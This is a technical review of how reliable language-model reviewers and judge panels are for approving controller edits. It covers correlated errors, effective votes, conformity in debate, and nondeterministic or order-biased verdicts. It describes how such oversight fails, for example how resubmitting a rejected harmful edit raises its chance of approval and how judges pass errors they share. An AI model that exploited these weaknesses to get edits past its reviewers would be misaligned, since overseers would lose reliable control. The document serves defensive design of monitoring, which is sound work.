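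To pass, a controller had to hold every output within 2% of its target for the last second of a five-second simulation. Before then it could overshoot by up to 100%, so an output with a target of 5 could reach 10 and the controller would still pass. That would be alarming in a robot arm near a person. Zhou and colleagues describe their criteria as feasibility screening, not safety verification.

In harder tests, Wei and colleagues gave coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) one hour to write a controller for a simulated machine as readable code without neural networks. A separate program then graded each controller on new runs, usually 40. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed in 215 of 330 sessions.

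Neither hand-written nor learned controllers were robust to changes in general. On one task, a humanoid had to move fast and score at least 90% of a learned policy's return. Three of nine sessions produced a hand-written controller that passed, but when Wei and colleagues reran those three with motors 20% weaker, none passed a single run. Another task required the same return at a slower pace, and the humanoid also had to keep walking under several physical changes. Two of nine sessions passed it, and their controllers stayed upright and moving in at least 15 of 16 reruns with the weaker motors. A learned policy that had trained on varied physics failed that task. Under strong pushes, however, all nine sessions failed, while another learned policy succeeded in 95% of runs.

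Reviewers who rely on a few simulations risk approving a controller that would fail a larger test. The agents could test their controllers on five trial runs before submitting them. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller's results on the last of these tests looked good enough to pass, but it then failed the larger hidden test. A reviewer with the same five runs would probably have approved these controllers.

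These scores will soon be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 after the sessions. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for a different robot benchmark, where average success rose from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2.

Language models can also search for failures, which is the Red-Team's job in the network-defence system. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), models propose simulator inputs meant to violate a requirement about timing. Larger models with more reasoning usually succeeded more often and needed fewer simulations. One of the harder requirements was violated only by inputs from gpt-5-mini, and another was never violated. This doesn't prove that the second requirement always holds. All three models tested were small ones from 2025, and a current model might find a violation.

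### Proofs that a program can check

A proof that a language model writes and a separate program checks can be much stronger evidence than the model's opinion. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for certificates for 105 systems. A certificate is a formula whose properties imply that a system is stable or safe. A Lyapunov function certifies stability because it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value falls as the system moves. A barrier certificate certifies safety by defining a boundary that the system cannot cross, with the starting states on one side and the unsafe states on the other.

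In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the nearest unsafe point is about 1.8 away. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a control law and a circle of radius 1 as the boundary. This left four statements to prove:

- The control law stays within its permitted range.
- All the starting states are inside the circle.
- All the unsafe states are outside it.
- Wherever the system is on the circle, it moves inwards.

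SMT solvers proved the first three statements. The statement about inward movement contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out on it. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. After two failed attempts, it used the error messages to write a third, which Lean accepted.

The new method verified 81 of the 105 systems, 63 of them without any feedback. Five other methods could together handle 51 of the systems. They certified 19 of these by their own criteria, but only 11 of those certificates passed the exact conditions. The new method verified 40 of the same 51. The 24 systems it did not verify may well be stable or safe, since failing to find a certificate does not show otherwise.

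Cao and colleagues' code sets the statement to be proved in advance, and the model writes only the proof. The code rejects proofs that contain gaps or extra assumptions, so a wrong argument fails even if it might have convinced a language-model judge. The same arrangement would suit a review layer, with the model writing the proof and fixed code accepting or rejecting it.

The systems in this test are mostly short formulas without random disturbances, and a neural network with 72,704 weights is harder to verify. Cao and colleagues cite work that verifies learned controllers against similar conditions, so it is possible in principle. Du and Chan consider exact verification of language models themselves infeasible with current methods. A practical proof would instead cover every setting the language model may choose, without relying on which one it chooses.

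Every such proof depends on the plant model. Even if someone had proved that the three fast humanoid controllers stay upright with motors at full strength, the controllers would still have failed with weaker motors. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving the result for a range of motor strengths. Some of Cao and colleagues' systems require this kind of proof, with one certificate that works for every value of an uncertain parameter. But engineers still have to choose the range, and they can check it only by measuring the real machine.

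### Turning requirements into formulas

A correct proof can also prove the wrong requirement. "The house must not get cold at night" could mean that the temperature never falls below 17 °C, or that it stays below 17 °C for at most an hour. Language models can usually write a well-formed formula for either reading. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a language model turned written requirements into queries for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing. Of these queries, 95.8% had correct syntax, but only 34.7% matched the reference exactly. A language-model judge rated another 31 queries as equivalent to the reference.

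The evidence on whether such formulas are right is indirect, because it comes mainly from ordinary software. *VerusEval* (2026) examined formal specifications that language models wrote for programs. Of those that passed an automatic verifier, 46.8% were provably equivalent to a reference specification. Many of the others may also be correct, since a missing proof of equivalence doesn't show an error. Still, passing a verifier doesn't show that a specification has the intended meaning.

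Having a language model judge the specification helps, but the model misses many errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications that it had written. Tests with concrete examples had found 191 of them faulty, and the model approved 49 of these, a false-approval rate of 26%. It rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the tests, a false-rejection rate of 8%. A newer model might do better, but running the examples takes little compute and catches errors that the judge misses.

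People also have trouble checking formulas, because few plant operators read temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of each formula corresponds to which part of the requirement, and discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. An operator who sees on the timeline that the formula allows the temperature to stay below 17 °C for 50 minutes can object without knowing any logic.

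A language model can also pick up a mistake from the thing it is supposed to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with a faulty program. Some of the resulting specifications wrongly accepted the program. In more than half of these cases, and in 82% of them for GPT-5.5, the faulty program had misled the model, rather than the specification merely being too weak.

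For a review layer, this suggests writing the formal requirement before any model reads the proposed edit. The Red-Team can then examine the edit for weaknesses but can no longer change the requirement.

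## How much several reviewers add to one

Proofs, solvers and simulations don't settle every question about an edit. A reviewer has to judge the rest, and any single reviewer makes mistakes. The obvious remedy is to have several reviewers vote, but how much this helps depends mainly on whether they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem and its condition

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each with the same probability above one half of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84.4% of the time, a majority of five 89.6% and a majority of nine 95.1%.

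Reviewers' errors are independent if learning that one reviewer got an edit wrong doesn't change the chance that another did too. Independent reviewers may still agree on most edits, because most of their verdicts are right. Errors are not independent when some edits are easier to misjudge than others. A night-time cap on a heat pump looks harmless to anyone who has data only from a mild week, so reviewers who share those data will all tend to approve it.

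For a majority vote to improve detection, reviewers also have to be right more than half the time on harmful edits alone. If 90% of edits are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no harmful edits. If five independent reviewers each catch 25% of harmful edits, a majority vote catches only 10.4%.

### Counting effective votes

To measure how much a panel loses to shared errors, record each verdict on a set of test edits as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two reviewers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correlation between their errors is:

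φ = (*P*(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

φ is 0 if both are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same edits. Suppose each is wrong on 25% of edits. Chance alone would make both wrong on 6.25%. If both are actually wrong on 13.75%, φ is 0.4.

Now average the errors of *k* reviewers. If each error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the sum contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of size φσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

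σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

For *n* independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.4, five reviewers are worth 1.9 independent ones and nine are worth 2.1. Even a thousand are worth less than 2.5, because the equivalent number of independent reviewers can't exceed 1/φ.

### About two votes from nine judges

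Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to pick the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

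| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The prediction comes from simulated judges that have the same error patterns as the real ones but vote independently. The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of that prediction and never meaningfully beat its best member. Agreement was also a weak sign of correctness. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

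Some of these apparent errors are disagreements about ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people had disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the nine models.

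Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found that together they amounted to 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

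More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On the first leaderboard, a rise of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Still, the finding suggests that combining the strongest models on the market is a poor way to get independent errors.

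Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Something similar could happen in the network-defence system, where one model both drafts and judges the edits.

Neither Kohli nor Kim and colleagues tested controller edits. Nobody has published the effective number of votes for a panel that reviews such edits, and it could be higher or lower than two.

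### Five reviewers with a shared blind spot

A small example shows how much shared errors can matter when reviewing edits. Suppose five reviewers each miss 25% of harmful edits and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. The panel could reject an edit when at least three, two or one of them object. In one case, all misses are independent. In the other, all five reviewers miss the same 15% of harmful edits and their remaining misses are independent, with each reviewer still missing 25% in total. False rejections are independent in both cases.

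| Rule | Harmful edits missed, independent | Harmful edits missed, 15% invisible | Sound edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 25.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Three of five must object | 10.4% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Two of five must object | 1.6% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| A single veto | 0.1% | 15.0% | 41.0% |

The blind spot raises the single-veto rule's misses about 150-fold and the majority rule's by about half. The veto rule relies on any one of the five reviewers catching a harmful edit, and none of them can catch an edit in the blind spot.

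With the blind spot, the veto catches only slightly more harmful edits than the majority but blocks many more sound ones. If 20 of every 100 proposed edits are harmful, the veto accepts 3 harmful edits and 47 sound ones, so 6% of the accepted edits are harmful. The majority accepts 3.2 harmful edits and 79 sound ones, so 3.9% are harmful. Requiring two objections catches almost as many harmful edits as the veto and blocks a fifth as many sound ones. The veto blocks 41% of sound edits in the worst case, but it would block fewer if reviewers wrongly rejected the same ones.

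More reviewers of the same kind can't lower the misses below 15% under any of these rules. A simulation that exposed half of the invisible edits would lower the misses to about 7.5%.

The effective number of votes, about 1.6 here, doesn't determine what share of harmful edits all the reviewers miss. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all harmful edits, and the first two miss them independently. If the third misses an edit exactly when the first two agree, φ is 0 for every pair, but all three miss the same 25% of edits, twice the 12.5% that full independence would give. If the third instead misses an edit exactly when the first two disagree, φ is still 0 for every pair, but the three never all miss the same edit.

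*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the size of the effect. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8%. Voting cannot bring the error rate below that true rate, because a vote cannot produce an answer that none of the members gave.

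A majority vote can also be wrong when at least one model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. A veto rule would work better in such cases if the lone dissenter is usually correct, which designers can find out only by testing.

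### Judges that approve too much

The worked example is optimistic in assuming that each reviewer catches 75% of harmful edits. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found much weaker detection in 14 language models that judged written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled much of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

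Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and it would have caught even less if the judges had missed items independently. If 14 independent judges each catch 25% of invalid items, at least half of them object to the same invalid item only about 4% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, when each judge catches less than half of the invalid items, adding independent judges makes the majority less likely to catch them.

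Jain and colleagues therefore tried a rule that rejects an item when at least four of the 14 judges object. This was an improvement, but the rule caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. They also needed human labels to compare thresholds and choose four.

Their other remedy was calibration. If *g* is the share of outputs that are valid, and a judge accepts a share *a* of valid outputs and *b* of invalid ones, the judge's approval rate should be:

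approval rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

If a judge approves 96% of valid outputs (*a*) and 75% of invalid ones (*b*), an approval rate of 94% means that only about 90% of the outputs are valid. Jain and colleagues fitted such equations to all 14 judges, using human labels for five of the models that wrote the feedback. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule, 4.8 for a majority vote with missing verdicts repaired, and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

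Calibration corrects the estimate of how many reviewed edits are harmful, for example about 10 in 100, but does not identify which ones. The estimate is also sensitive to errors when judges barely distinguish good edits from bad ones. In the example, each percentage point of error in the approval rate shifts the estimate by almost five points.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 language-model evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, where the main problem was false alarms rather than over-approval. If one output in a thousand is actually bad, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for each real failure. MagicSchool's panels stop at the first judge that passes an output, which keeps false alarms and costs low. Using that rule on a controller would be reckless, because five independent reviewers who each miss 25% of harmful edits would together let 76%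 through.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the opposite rule on database queries written by language models. Panels of one to six open models accepted a query only if every member approved it, and each query was run on ten test databases to determine whether it was correct. Small panels of strong models reduced false approvals while still passing many correct queries. The results depended heavily on which models were on the panel, so testing combinations is better than giving an arbitrary extra model a veto. Checking queries is more like checking edits than judging sentences is, but this evidence is still indirect.

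### Weighing votes that depend on each other

If two reviewers nearly always vote alike, their joint approval is little more evidence than one approval. A simple majority counts it twice. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a formula from physics to correct for this. It gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote alike, and both may differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. Writing *J* = 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the best rule is to answer yes when:

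*b*₀ + Σ *aⱼJⱼ* + Σ *bⱼₖJⱼJₖ* ≥ 0

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second runs over pairs of reviewers and counts their agreement as evidence. Suppose reviewers split at random on sound edits but all vote the same way on harmful ones, approving half of them and rejecting the other half. A single vote carries no information and a majority is useless, but unanimity, even unanimous approval, is a strong sign of harm. Real reviewers won't behave this neatly, but the example shows that correlated votes can contain information that a majority vote discards.

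Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the weights from the votes of ten judges, without using the correct answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Best dependence-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a text to a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

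Kohli tried three ways of reweighting votes and found little benefit. The two stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The third, which used the correlations between votes, closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

Both results can hold because the two studies made different comparisons. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their rule with other ways of voting, including a simple majority, which was a weak baseline on summaries and did little better than chance there. They didn't report the best single judge, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge beat the panel. Kohli didn't test rules with pair terms, so the conclusion that no weighting scheme could do better applies only to weighted votes. The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, and a rule that uses the pattern of votes may extract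 more information. But if every judge confidently approves a harmful edit in the same way as a sound one, no formula can distinguish them.

Getting enough data to fit the full model is a practical obstacle for review layers. With five reviewers, the model has 31 parameters to estimate. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 items for each task, whereas the network-defence study had 25 edits in total.

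### Voting against discussion

Discussion can spread errors as well as good arguments. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared it with a simple vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions, and then either voted at once or read one another's answers and revised their own for several rounds before voting. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Model | One copy | Immediate vote | Best form of debate |
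|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting therefore produced all of the average gain, and debate reduced it. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each member treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a member has six counts for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. A similar member answers correctly 60% of the time. After reading that answer, the first member's belief becomes 7/11 if the answer is right and 6/11 if it is wrong. Weighted by the 60% and 40% chances of those outcomes, its average belief is still exactly 60%. Reading more answers changes individual beliefs but doesn't raise their average.

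The argument assumes that members find a right answer no more persuasive than a wrong one. If they can recognise good reasoning, discussion should help, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a rival theory that proves this under suitable conditions. The measured gains can be tiny. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), debate among different models scored 54.04% on difficult science questions, compared with 52.53% for independent voting. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions, in which case the difference would be three answers.

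Models in an ensemble often adopt the majority's answer whether or not it is right. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that several other models had agreed on a particular answer, which was wrong. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on general multiple-choice questions, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions about obscure facts. Adding one correct dissenter lowered the rate to 15.3% on the general questions and 54.9% on the obscure facts. Models gave way most on subjects where their knowledge was weakest, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

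Telling a reviewer to stand firm makes it less likely to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a correct answer from the group. With the most effective published instruction, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers on general questions but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Only reasoning step by step before answering improved both rates, and only on subjects where the models could work out the answer for themselves.

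Labels on the other members also affect a model's answers, even when the labels are meaningless. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time when its sources had no label, 16.7% when the sources belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Adding one correct dissenter from another group raised conformity to the model's own group to 21.4%. Removing names and roles from verdicts before reviewers read them would be a simple precaution.

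Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for why discussion helps in some studies and not in others. Their model has three rates:

- *c* is how often a member who disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer instead of its own.
- *a* is how often such a member then adopts that answer as its own.
- *γ* is how strongly visible disagreement moves members towards the right answer, after subtracting moves in the wrong direction.

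When nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by about 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*. The minority grows only if *c* is below a critical value:

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.6, the critical value of *c* is one third. The minority grows by 12% a round when *c* is 0.2, but shrinks by 15% a round when *c* is 0.5, and the discussion then ends in agreement on the wrong answer.

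Mansuri and colleagues tested this on tasks in which each member held different clues and the group could find the answer only by pooling them. The gain from discussion shrank as members hid more of their disagreement, and grew when they were instructed to answer honestly. Of four models tested, forcing members to state their own views helped only gpt-4o-mini, the model in the network-defence system. The other three already stated in public what they answered in private.

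Reasoning before answering reduced the gain here, although it halved conformity in the study by Soffer and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues used questions that a model can answer alone, so careful reasoning helps it keep a correct answer. In the pooled-clue tasks, a reasoning model tended to adopt the majority's answer and share only the evidence that supported it.

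It is probably safest for a review layer to collect every verdict before any discussion, then share the evidence behind each objection without the vote count. An early objection could stay in force unless a test resolves it, so a reviewer that drops a correct objection under pressure would do less harm.

### Different models, tools, data and roles

Choosing **models** from different developers helps less than designers might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, rearrange the definition of φ to show how often two reviewers accept the same false claim:

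*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One test used pairs from 15 open models, with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairs from different families had a lower φ than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but their rate of shared false approvals was only a little lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

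A different but weaker reviewer can leave the panel no better off, because the share of harmful edits that two reviewers both miss depends on each one's miss rate as well as on φ, the correlation between their misses. If each reviewer misses 25% of harmful edits, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping φ at 0.36 and lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 20% reduces them to 9.8%. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

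Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one could ask both reviewers separately whether an edit raises the backlog and whether it lowers it. If both say yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' written answers accepted. It misses mistakes that both reviewers make consistently.

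Tools can make reviewers' errors less alike if the tool's result settles the question, rather than the model's reading of that result. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compares language-model judges with Vouch, a method that tests simulators written by language models before releasing the simulators' answers. When both released the same number of answers, a judge with tools let through 1.4% wrong answers and Vouch 0.0%. A judge without tools, compared on a different subset, let through 1.1%, so tools gave no obvious advantage. In the network-defence system, the coded stress tests are more likely than a fifth language model to catch what the four roles miss.

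Giving reviewers different data should help most when a shared summary hides the problem. If one reviewer receives the raw readings and the others only the mean and the 95th percentile, that reviewer can detect an overload the others can't. The pooled-clue experiments suggest that, for the group to benefit, the reviewer must also report the overload and not be outvoted. Nobody seems to have measured how much φ falls when reviewers of a controller receive different data.

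Giving reviewers different roles probably adds little if only their instructions differ. When Kohli reworded the task and reversed the order of the labels, the panel still had about 2.2 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 1.94. Kohli didn't test personas or specialist roles, and a role with its own data or tools might do better. Chang and colleagues found that separate roles widened the range of proposals, but trained policies decided which proposals were good.

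Judges built in different ways can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheaper, faster grading models with ordinary language models. When one of the grading models was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases.

### Where panels do help

A panel is useful when nobody knows which reviewer is best. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best single judge, and it was a different model on MNLI than on SNLI. A designer without labelled edits might just as easily choose the worst judge, and a panel protects against that. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Verga and colleagues in which several smaller models from different families matched human judgements better than one large model did, at a seventh of the cost.

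Voting also removes errors that vary from call to call. This is how five copies of one small model gained 5 to 10 points in experiments by Choi and colleagues. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated calls to a single model when the models were of similar quality.

Careful selection can improve a panel further. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker judges that made different errors. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56%. Based on simulations, *BayesJudge* (2026) recommends pairing judges with opposite biases, although one of its single judges had a slightly lower error than the recommended pair (0.078 compared with 0.082).

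All of these methods need test cases with known answers. For a controller, engineers can make them by planting harmful edits among the real ones in a simulator, then count the planted edits that every reviewer approves. Forty planted edits would be a reasonable start. As with 40 simulated runs, though, even if at least one reviewer rejected each planted edit, every reviewer could still approve about 7% of harmful edits.

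## Repeatability and clarity of verdicts

Counting the planted edits that a reviewer approves is of little use if repeating the test would give a different count. A reviewer is repeatable if it always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. It is robust if its verdict survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question or listing the new rules before the old ones. It is correct if it approves sound edits and rejects harmful ones.

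A reviewer's verdicts can be perfectly repeatable and always wrong. Suppose the Judge in the network-defence system misreads the sign of the stress-test differences, so that it treats a 2-millisecond increase in delay as a reduction. It would approve every edit that lengthens the delay and reject every edit that shortens it, however often anyone repeats or rewords the question. Planting a single edit whose effect on delay is already known would expose the mistake.

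Poor repeatability is harmful in itself, because a reviewer that gives two different verdicts on the same edit must be wrong at least once. It is more harmful if rejected edits can be resubmitted. If a reviewer approves a particular harmful edit in only 10% of calls, submitting it seven times gives it a 52% chance of at least one approval. The network-defence pipeline could resubmit edits this way because it keeps no memory of those rejected.

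### Why one prompt can produce two verdicts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks a token. If "approve" has a probability of 55% and "reject" 45%, and the program picks at random in those proportions, two calls will disagree about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

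Even then the verdict can change, because the probabilities vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying server load as the main cause. Other customers' traffic can therefore change a close verdict. One changed token early in an explanation also affects all the text that follows it.

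*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Using 32-bit numbers removed most of the differences. Engineers who run their own model can also use software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this slowed the model by about 34% on average, which would matter little for a review layer that edits rules every few hours. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose to run such software, so rerunning a logged prompt may not reproduce the logged verdict.

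The model can also change without notice. Many customers request a model by a general name rather than a dated version, and the provider decides what that name refers to. Even when the reported version stays the same, the provider may have changed the software or hardware that runs it.

### How often verdicts change

Nobody seems to have measured repeatability for verdicts on controller edits. The available figures come from judges that compare two written answers and pick the better one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 such comparisons, repeating each one 50 times at the default temperature of 1 and 10 times at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four larger or newer models at temperature zero, with ten runs of 5,000 comparisons.

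| Study | Judge | Temperature | Repeats | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 50 | 13.3% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 50 | 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 10 | 7.9% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 10 | 4.9% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.13% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 5.2% |
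| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 3.6% |

The two studies count changes in verdict differently. If a judge approves eight times and rejects twice, Yagubyan's measure is 20%, the share of calls outside the majority. Ayyagari's is 36%, the share of pairs of runs that disagree (16 of 45). Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two answers between repeats, so order may have caused some of the changes at temperature 1.

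Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Claude Haiku's near-perfect repeatability score may be partly an artefact of caching. Ayyagari didn't switch caching off, so the platform may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of a new one.

This instability has little effect on model rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same five models at the top in all ten runs, because each ranking averages hundreds of verdicts. A review layer has no such averaging, because a single verdict decides whether each edit takes effect.

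Repeating the call and taking the majority makes a verdict more repeatable. In Yagubyan's data, one call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and it took a majority of 11 calls to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable comparisons, a majority of 15 calls reached only 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. If a reviewer approves a harmful edit in 70% of calls, a majority of 11 independent calls approves it 92% of the time. It may be better to treat a split among repeated calls as a sign of doubt and pass the edit to a person or a further test.

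### Wording and order

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero and measured the repeatability of 16 of them, with three to five runs per comparison and no caching. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest preference for one position. It chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a neutral judge would have chosen each position equally often. A judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 1 for repeatability.

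Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in about 9% of cases for the median judge on everyday questions, and in 17% on harder questions with objectively correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the model in the network-defence system, the rates were 12.7% and 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder questions. Norman and colleagues suppressed step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may behave differently in normal use. Order may also affect a reviewer of edits, even though it doesn't choose between two essays, because its prompt puts one rule set before the other and one possible verdict before the other.

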